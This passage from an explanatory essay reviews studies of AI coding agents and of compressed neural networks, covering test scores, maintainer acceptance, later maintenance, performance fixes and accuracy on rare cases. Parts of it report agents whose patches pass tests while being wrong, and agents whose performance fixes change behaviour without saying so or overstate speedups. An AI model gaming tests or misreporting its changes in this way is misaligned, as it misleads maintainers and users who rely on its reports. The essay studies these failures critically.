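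Projects new to AI kept much of their gain in speed. Six months after adopting agents, they were still adding at least 49% more lines than predicted, so the gain can last longer than it did with Cursor. Projects that had already used an AI editor had a brief increase in commits, but by the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines than predicted. If agents made the code in those projects more complex, the added complexity was not a displaced cost, because it came without a lasting gain in output.

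It isn't clear that agents caused the higher complexity. In the projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher than predicted two months before the first pull request from an agent. The earlier editors may have raised it, or the matched projects may have been a poor comparison. Agarwal and colleagues call such differences "concerning" but think they are too isolated to show that the two groups were on different trends. All three researchers also worked on the Cursor study, and they used the estimator that had produced the larger effects on quality in that study. Their results extend the evidence to newer tools and additional projects, but they aren't independent confirmation.

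*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found the opposite effect for larger structural flaws. It compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 that had not. It measured architectural smells, which are signs of poor organisation among the main parts of a program, such as two parts that each depend on the other. The density of these smells was 6.7% lower after adoption. Density can fall when the code grows faster than the number of smells, so the total may still have risen. But the result is evidence against the view that agents make every aspect of code worse.

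Better instructions may also help. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links configuration files that tell the AI how to work on a project to a smaller loss of quality after adopting agents. Teams that write such files may also be more careful, which could explain the link. Every adopter in the Cursor study had such a file, so having one is clearly not enough to prevent a loss of quality.

### Rework and experienced developers

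Before a project merges a pull request, an experienced developer usually reviews it and may ask for changes. Some of the extra work that fast coding creates can therefore fall on reviewers, who didn't write the code.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues looked for this shift after the June 2021 preview release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Copilot officially supported only five programming languages at first, so they compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others. They could not see who used Copilot, but Microsoft's staff were among the few people with access.

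Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and received 4.3% more pull requests. Rework, which the study measured as commits added to a pull request after its submission, rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. Larger pull requests may account for this small increase, since lines rose more than pull requests and the analysis did not adjust for pull request size.

The effects on individuals look more serious. Among 1,699 contributors, the most active quarter made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped newcomers contribute but left experienced developers with more checking to do.

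By the study's estimate, each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Unless those reviews were exceptionally long, they can't explain the whole fall in commits. Regression to the mean may have contributed, since people who are unusually active one year tend to be less active the next. Comparing core developers with equally active developers in other languages would remove this effect, but the published equations don't clearly show that the study did this.

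However, reviewers can run out of time. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers used to pay people for reporting security flaws. The project ended those payments in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' time without revealing real problems. The people submitting the reports had saved themselves effort and left the checking to the maintainers.

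### Speed and stability in Google's surveys

Most users care more about whether software works than about how complex its code is. Google's DORA research group surveys software professionals about this every year, measuring throughput and instability. Throughput is how quickly changes reach users. Instability, which serves as its counter-metric, covers releases that need immediate repair and unplanned releases made to fix problems.

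DORA has long argued that speed and stability go together. Its 2013 research suggested that teams became more reliable by releasing smaller changes much more often. A small change is easier to test, and if it fails, the cause is easier to find. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, working this way makes each task easier instead of forcing the tasks to compete.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". DORA sorted respondents into seven kinds of team, and the two best kinds, which made up nearly 40% of the sample, combined high throughput with low instability. This is good evidence that fast delivery need not make software unreliable, but not that every team can speed up safely right away. The best teams may have spent years building automated tests, and a team without those tests may still have to choose between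 speed and stability.

AI use has not so far improved both throughput and stability. In DORA's 2024 survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. The 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people linked AI adoption to higher throughput, but still to higher instability. DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted to work faster, while their systems for testing and releasing software have not kept up.

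Yet 59% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% said it had made it worse. Releases could still fail more often if each piece of code is slightly better but teams release more than they can test. Respondents could also be mistaken. DORA cites a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

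The survey's estimated link between AI adoption and code quality may also come partly from how DORA defined adoption. Its measure combines reliance on AI, frequency of use and trust in the quality of AI's output, and people who trust that output are likely to say that their code is good. The link between adoption and instability is less open to this objection, because trusting AI gives people no obvious reason to report more failed releases. It is still a correlation from a single survey, and 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode where it works largely unsupervised.

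DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to calculating financial returns that relies on the 2025 research. DORA warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code, and expects most organisations to become less productive for a while before they benefit. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide's sample calculator assumes, for planning rather than as a measured result, that AI raises the share of changes that fail from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime.

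### Newer evidence from companies

Companies that sell development tools have published more recent data, although they have an interest in finding problems their products can solve. CircleCI (2026), whose service automatically tests and builds software, analysed 28 million runs from September 2025. The average number of runs per day had risen by 59% in a year, but the median team's by only 4%.

Developers usually draft changes on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and then merge them into the main branch, which holds the version intended for users. According to Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored CircleCI's report, the median team's activity rose by 15% on feature branches but fell by 7% on the main branch. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in five years. A team that counted only its activity on feature branches would have seen an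 improvement while it merged less. These figures compare different years, not teams with and without AI, so AI may not be the only cause.

Counting merged pull requests can also exaggerate progress. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* associates AI assistants with 98% more merged pull requests but only 21% more completed tasks. On those figures, the average completed task took about 64% more pull requests than before, and each one had to be reviewed.

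Code review is likely to be a bottleneck for work by AI agents. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from the analytics company LinearB on 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations, in which those written by agents waited more than five times as long for review as the others. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of those written by people. In weaker organisations, 37% of agents' pull requests were. Teams surveyed by the toolmaker JetBrains also said the volume of AI-generated changes slowed their reviews, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

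Companies may also be pushing developers to optimise a proxy. This pressure is hard to find in the open-source studies, where nobody is known to have set targets for lines or commits. In an Atlassian survey described in ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, six in ten developers said their employer treated AI use as a measure of productivity, and four in ten said they used AI more often than necessary because they felt that others expected it. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week had fallen from 68% to 25% in a year, and half said they spent at least four hours a week managing its output. An employer who rewards AI use gives developers a reason to generate more code even when checking it takes more time than generating it saved.

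Much of this evidence is old for such a fast-moving technology. The Cursor data end in August 2025 and the data on autonomous agents in November 2025, and later models may write simpler code. He et al. found slightly weaker effects on quality when they grouped projects by the date they adopted Cursor, which could reflect improving models or differences between the projects. They also point out that complexity scores were designed for code that people write. If agents make most of the later changes, extra complexity will be a serious problem only if it slows the agents down or causes them to make mistakes.

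## Coding agents: passing tests and later maintenance

Several studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents struggle with new tasks in code that agents wrote earlier. The results suggest that complicated code causes them less trouble than mistakes that the tests missed or nobody repaired.

### How tests grade a change

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses problems that the developers of open-source projects have already fixed. An agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. It can run the tests already in the project but never sees the ones that developers added with their own fix. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests:

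- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. They check that the problem has gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A patch counts as correct if it passes every test in both groups, but *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that passing does not guarantee correctness. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests check a function that makes text safe to display, but not a second function that relies on it to process web addresses. A patch can change the first function, leave out the matching change to the second, and still pass.

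Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests so specific that they would reject some correct fixes that are written differently.

Early estimates of how many wrong patches pass were fairly low. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of an early GPT-4 agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three later systems were wrong. A more aggressive search found many more. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked for quality. Its patches passed the tests on 85.0% of tasks. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then tried to write a new test that the developers' fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. The patches survived this audit on only 58.2% of tasks, so the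 auditor overturned nearly a third of those that had passed. (The paper's text puts it at 26.8% of passing patches, but that is the share of all tasks.)

The audit probably counts some acceptable patches as wrong, because it treats the developers' fix as the right answer even for inputs where the description doesn't specify the correct behaviour.

### What maintainers would accept

Tests do not measure whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would want the code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of this question. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and most of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers were not told who had written each patch.

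Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that figure as a baseline. For example, a model whose patches were acceptable on 34% of tasks received an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

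The adjustment is fair if maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap look larger than it was.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some did not properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two kinds of problem, but they do not cover the third. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did. Standards also varied between reviewers. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 points for pytest, a testing tool with only one reviewer in the study.

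METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also prevent many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

The study shows that test scores exaggerate how useful agents are, but it does not show that optimising for those scores made their code worse. METR also estimated how long a task takes a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this rose from 4 to 50 minutes when success meant passing tests, and from 2 to 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. These estimates are rough, but the models improved on both measures. Similarly, under Europe's old laboratory test for cars, emissions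 on the road fell by much less than the official figures.

### The same task from two starting points

A maintainer's decision is still only a prediction. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on later maintenance using their benchmark, SWE-Maintain.

1. The researchers took three successive changes from the history of a real Python project and turned each into a task. They built 100 such sequences from 50 projects.
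2. They replayed the developers' own changes to check that each one passed the tests for every task so far. (They dropped a few tests whose behaviour a later change deliberately altered.)
3. An agent did all three tasks in order, each time starting from the code it had left behind.
4. The same agent also did the second and third tasks starting from the developers' code.

Both runs of a task used the same model, instructions and hidden tests, so the main difference was who had written the earlier changes. Five coding systems, including Claude Code, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

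Agents' solve rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and it was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. The drop averaged 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

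The loss grew to 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's code passed all the earlier tests at the start of the task. In the table, success means solving the new task with all earlier tests passing.

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference (points) | Difference on new task alone (points) |
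|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |

Agents did no worse with agents' code that passed every earlier test, although they should have if that code were harder to extend. The difference was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), excluding tasks that the earlier work had already completed and a few that the researchers couldn't check. Code that failed an earlier test accounted for about nine-tenths of the loss on new tasks.

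Much of the 14-point loss follows from the study's definition of success. An inherited failure counts against every later task until an agent repairs it, and nobody had asked the agents to do so or shown them the failing tests. But this doesn't explain the 7.6-point loss on the new task alone. In one case, Claude Code had to add a function that read a list of code changes from text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the tests. The next task needed similar code, so Claude Code copied its faulty method and failed again. It succeeded at that task when it started from the developers' version instead.

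Most inherited failures came from unfinished or incorrect work rather than from agents breaking features that had worked. When the second task starts, the only earlier tests are those for the first task, which agents had failed about 57% of the time. In 28% of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task.

SWE-Maintain is good evidence that agents' mistakes spread, but mostly not evidence of displacement. Displacement would mean that an agent improved its test score at the expense of later work, and an agent that fails the tests has not improved its score. When agents did pass the tests, the next agent was not measurably worse off on average.

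One of its cases comes closer. Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Code from later in the project's history then relied on the names that the agent had left undefined, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed. The experiment's design is partly responsible for this result, because in a real project, whoever added the later code would have been working with the agent's version and would probably have noticed the missing names.

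### Small projects and easy cases

There are two reasons not to conclude from SWE-Maintain that agents' code is as easy to maintain as developers' code. First, the projects and changes were small. Half of the projects had no more than 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' typical change altered 17 lines in one file. An agent can read a whole program of that length, so poor organisation may hardly slow it down. Second, three tasks are too few for untidy code to build up.

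Third, the 647 pairs in which the agent's code passed were easier than the rest. When agents started from the developers' code, they succeeded on 54% of these pairs, compared with 24% of the others. The comparison within the 647 pairs is fair because both runs attempt the same task, but it provides little evidence about the code that agents write when they struggle and only just pass. The confidence interval for the new task alone also includes a loss of up to 3.8 points, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

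Later maintenance may be less difficult in practice than in the experiment, because developers usually add tests to the project with each change. An agent that could run those tests might notice a failure and repair it.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code was less maintainable even when it passed the tests. They took 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, which mostly involve much larger projects. They deleted the contents of some functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests but still contained the problem the original task was meant to fix. An agent then tried to fix that problem, starting from either the rewritten code or the developers' code.

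Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases, agents succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64% of those cases they succeeded from the developers' code. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Complexity scores did not explain these results. The clearest clue in the code was a difference in how the two versions handled errors and invalid input. For example, the developers' function might report an error where the agent's version returned a default value. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the developers' code would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. However, an AI judge could trace the failing test to such a difference in only about a fifth of the failures it examined, so most of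 the gap is still unexplained.

The experiment also favours the developers' code, because people wrote the follow-up problem and its tests for that code. A test may pass only if the code reports exactly the same error as the original function. If the agent's version had been in the codebase from the start, later developers would have written their tests around it. Some of the disadvantage is therefore a mismatch with the tests, although such mismatches are a real problem when an agent rewrites code that other software already depends on.

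The two studies disagree about whether code that passes its tests can still cause problems later, but neither found that more complex code made the next agent more likely to fail. The higher complexity in projects that adopted Cursor may therefore be a weaker sign of future trouble than it seems, at least if agents make the later changes, since neither study had people make them.

### Code quality over repeated changes

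The code itself declines more clearly over longer sequences of changes. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program from scratch and then extended it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. One problem begins with a tool that searches only Python source code, and later stages add other programming languages, more flexible searches and automatic corrections. The instructions describe what the program must do but not how to organise it.

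The study tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, the researchers gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(number of lines).

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 50%.

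Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines as the agent kept adding nearly identical blocks. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 across 473 human-written Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human-written projects. No people attempted the same 36 problems, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

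Orlanski and colleagues then told three models to avoid a list of bad habits. With GPT 5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the instructions mainly improved the initial code, and quality usually still declined as the program grew. Only GPT 5.4's code improved from the first stage to the last.

The instructions may also have reduced how often models passed every test. GPT 5.5 did so at 29 of the 196 stages without them and at 18 with them, while GPT 5.3 Codex did so at the same number of stages either way. The figures without the instructions came from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop. A trade-off between tidy code and passing tests is plausible if both draw on the same limited effort, but it cannot be a fixed one, since GPT 5.5 had the highest pass rate of the 15 models as well as the lowest erosion and verbosity.

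It is less clear that the untidy code did harm. The share of stages at which agents passed the core-feature tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost of each stage more than doubled. But later stages may simply have been harder, and each one started with a larger program. SWE-Maintain's method could separate these effects from that of untidiness, by asking the agent to add the same feature to a tidied version of its program. Until someone does this, SlopCodeBench is only weak evidence that untidy code causes agents to fail, though it is strong evidence that their code becomes less tidy.

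### Faster code that gives different answers

Performance fixes, changes meant to make software faster, are a clearer case of displacement. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed to open-source projects. They rebuilt 30 of the accepted fixes and measured the software's speed before and after each one.

Eighteen of the 30 changes made the software faster, by at least as much as the agent had claimed if it gave a figure. Three made it faster but fell short of the claim, six made no significant difference, and three made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also altered the software's behaviour in a way that their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle.

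The tests that came with the fixes rarely checked for either problem. In 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could run these tests on the old code, the tests passed, so they could not show that the fix had made anything faster. One fix came with a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken 0.04 milliseconds before the change.

A coding agent's fix to java-util, a library for Java programs, meets all three conditions for a displaced cost. The agent replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a method that works only if the keys are in order. Searching 600 keys became 4.8 times as fast, but the new code could fail to find a key that a program had added in descending order. The same change caused both the speedup and the failure, and the failure affected anyone whose program needed that key. The failure was also avoidable, since the project later corrected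 the error.

These 30 fixes are not a representative sample. Qi and colleagues chose ones that were easy to run and had changed a test, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower. They also didn't re-run any human fixes. A 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel, which Qi and colleagues cite, found that people make similar mistakes. Of 98 human optimisations of JavaScript code, 16% made it slower in at least one JavaScript engine.

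### Agents and people in the same projects

A broader comparison, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), found no general disadvantage for agents. It examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged pull request, the study followed the most heavily changed file for 90 days.

| Author | Share reverted within 90 days |
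|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human figure. Agents' changes were also less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% of changes compared with 4.6%). Claude Code was an exception, at 9.5%, but its changes were much larger.

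Kraishan reports that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per line than human code. The measure tends to give larger changes lower scores, however, because it divides the number of later commits to a file by the size of the original change. If a file receives five commits in 90 days, a 50-line change to it scores 10 per 100 lines and a 500-line change scores 1. Claude Code's median score was about a tenth of the human one, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long, so the result probably reflects size more than quality.

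The figures for reverted changes have a similar weakness. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the same file, so some may have undone a different change. People also choose which tasks to give to which agent, and Codex may have received easier ones. Even so, widespread problems caused by agents' code within three months would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures, though problems that took longer to emerge would not.

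Qi and colleagues also compared agents with people in five busy projects. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. But many people merge their own changes without anyone else's approval. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of people's.

### Checking what the tests missed

Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the tests from every earlier task and running all of them after each change. This counter-metric takes little effort and would catch most of the failures that agents in their study passed on to the next task, but it can't catch changes in behaviour that nobody has tested. To find those, Qi and colleagues generated new inputs, ran the old and new code on each, and looked for differences. Their method found the unmentioned changes in 14 of the 30 performance fixes, although someone still has to decide which differences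 are mistakes.

A more ambitious approach replaces tests with a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do for every valid input. Software can then check a proof that the code meets the specification. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, it solved about 95% of tasks instead of 85%, partly because the specification also showed which functions to change. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually left out part of the behaviour the task required. A proof based on such a specification doesn't check the missing behaviour, just as an incomplete set of tests doesn't.

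## Compressed neural networks: average accuracy and rare cases

An average score can hide mistakes even on items that a test includes, if the system improves on other items. This matters when engineers compress neural networks, because they usually judge the compressed network by its average accuracy.

### Pruning and quantization

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output using millions or billions of numbers called weights. Pruning removes some weights by setting them to zero, often the ones already closest to zero. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits.

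Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, describe the standard method. For a group of weights stored in N bits each, the step size is

s = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1),

and the software rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of s. If the largest weight is 0.7, then s is 0.1 with 4 bits, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits, s is about 0.0055 and the same weight becomes 0.342. More careful methods first run sample text, called calibration data, through the network to find which weights matter most, and then store those more precisely.

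In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) compressed a language model with 70 billion weights from 131 GB to 38 GB at 4 bits and 23 GB at 2 bits. Size and speed determine whether a model can run on a given phone or computer, and engineers can summarise what was lost in a single figure, average accuracy.

Suppose a test has 10,000 items, of which 100 are rare. The original network gets 80 of the rare items and 8,910 of the others right, so its accuracy is 89.9%. After compression, it gets only 50 of the rare items right but 30 more of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 89.9%, although its accuracy on rare items has fallen from 80% to 50%. Because rare items make up only 1% of the test, even a large drop in accuracy on them has little effect on the average.

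*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of items that both get right can range from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, the overlap could be as low as 20%, while at 90% it must be at least 80%. Higher accuracy therefore limits how much can change without affecting the average, but even at 90%, a compressed model could fail on every item in a group that makes up 1% of the test, when the original model got them all right.

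### What pruned image networks forgot

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses in networks that recognise objects in photographs. Training involves chance, so they trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They then counted the classes of object for which accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the average, and the images for which the networks' most common answer had changed. These are the results for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

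| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (two methods) | 76.1–76.5% | 119–144 | 2,093–2,193 |

The row for 16-bit weights serves as a control, because rounding from 32 to 16 bits barely changes a network. At the study's significance threshold, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone, and separately trained networks disagree about some images. Pruning 30% of the weights therefore had no clear effect on particular classes. Pruning 70% had a clear effect, although average accuracy fell by less than two points. The classes that lost accuracy relative to the average lost more, on average, than the other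 classes gained.

Some of the affected images were poor test items. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate official label, compared with 9% of the rest. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects, or an object that is easily confused with a similar one. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly. Failing to match a wrong label does no harm, so the counts of affected images overstate the harm.

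### Which groups bore the errors

In a second study, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The study gives the relative increases in error, which imply these rates:

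| Error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a person blond who isn't | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Misses a blond person | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They conclude that compression sacrifices rare groups to preserve the average. The other rows support this less clearly, since missed blonds rose more among women and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age is more convincing, because total errors rose by 49% for older men and only 8% for younger ones.

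These experiments establish cause better than most of the evidence about refineries or software projects, because the researchers compressed the networks themselves and kept an uncompressed group for comparison. The shared resource is the network's capacity, and when few weights are left, training favours the patterns that appear in the most images.

### Answers that flip

Compression can also change which questions a language model answers correctly, even when its overall accuracy barely changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization methods to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and gave them seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one of the 8-bit methods caused hardly any flips.

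Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. This is why the gains nearly match the losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. In one 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If such a model began with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it would lose 30 of them and change 53 wrong ones. About a third of those 53, or 18, would become right even if the model chose among the other options at random. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

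Flips alone do not show that anyone is worse off, since many replace one near-guess with another. Dutta and colleagues call them only a warning. They also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-part questions. All six compressed versions of the largest Llama 2 model scored lower than the original, but three of the six compressed versions of the 13-billion-weight model scored higher than the original.

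### Languages and long inputs

How far a language model can be quantized before it degrades depends mostly on its size and the quantization method, and small models degrade first. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights kept its accuracy of about 50% at roughly 6 bits per weight, though 16% of its answers differed from those of the 8-bit version. Its accuracy fell to 37% at 4 bits and was no better than chance at 3 bits.

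Compression also harms performance more in less common languages. Marie and Fujita tested five models on translation between English and 55 languages. The table shows how much compression changed two of the models' scores for translation from English, on a scale that runs to about 100. Both models used formats from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

| Model | Bits | Japanese | French | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
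|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 2 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −16.2 | −17.3 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 2 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −4.4 | −8.8 |

A point on this scale does not mean the same thing in every language, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But as the resource models predict, there is slack at 4 bits, especially in the larger model, and at 2 bits the loss falls mainly on languages the model already handled less well. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found similarly that at 3 bits, the ability of models with fewer than 4 billion weights to predict text worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

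Automatic scores may understate the loss from compression. Borgersen and Goodwin cite a 2024 study of multilingual models in which most automatic tests showed a drop of less than 3%, while human judges found an average drop of 13.1%.

Even at 4 bits, compressed models can lose accuracy on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on tasks such as finding one fact hidden in a text the length of a novel. Across all tasks, 8-bit versions lost less than one percentage point on average. Three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses grew as the text got longer. The method that lost 6.9 points was the default 4-bit method in widely used software. With it, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual version of the fact-finding task, but the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained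 0.6, so 4-bit compression does not inevitably cause such a loss.

In the same study, the rarest cases did not always lose the most accuracy. With that method, widely used languages other than English lost 14 points and the least common languages lost 8.4, perhaps because the models were less accurate in those languages to begin with.

### Common and obscure facts

Rare facts seem to survive compression better than common ones. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models, using questions about well-known and obscure subjects. After mild compression, the models still answered questions about well-known subjects more accurately, but their accuracy on those questions had fallen proportionally more. Mekala and colleagues likewise found that biographies written by 4-bit models lost the most accuracy, up to 3.7 points,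 when the subjects were famous.

This result is evidence against a general rule that compression loses whatever is rare. But it may partly reflect how few questions about obscure subjects the models answered correctly before compression. Some of those correct answers may also have been easy guesses, such as a person's nationality from their name, which the models could still make after losing stored facts.

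Compression usually causes modest losses of factual knowledge on average. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found no loss of factual recall serious enough to rule out quantization, and sometimes found an improvement, though it did not test 1-bit or 2-bit quantization. But individual answers are less stable. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong on one of their two tests, and the models often remained fairly confident in the new answers.

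### Refusing harmful requests

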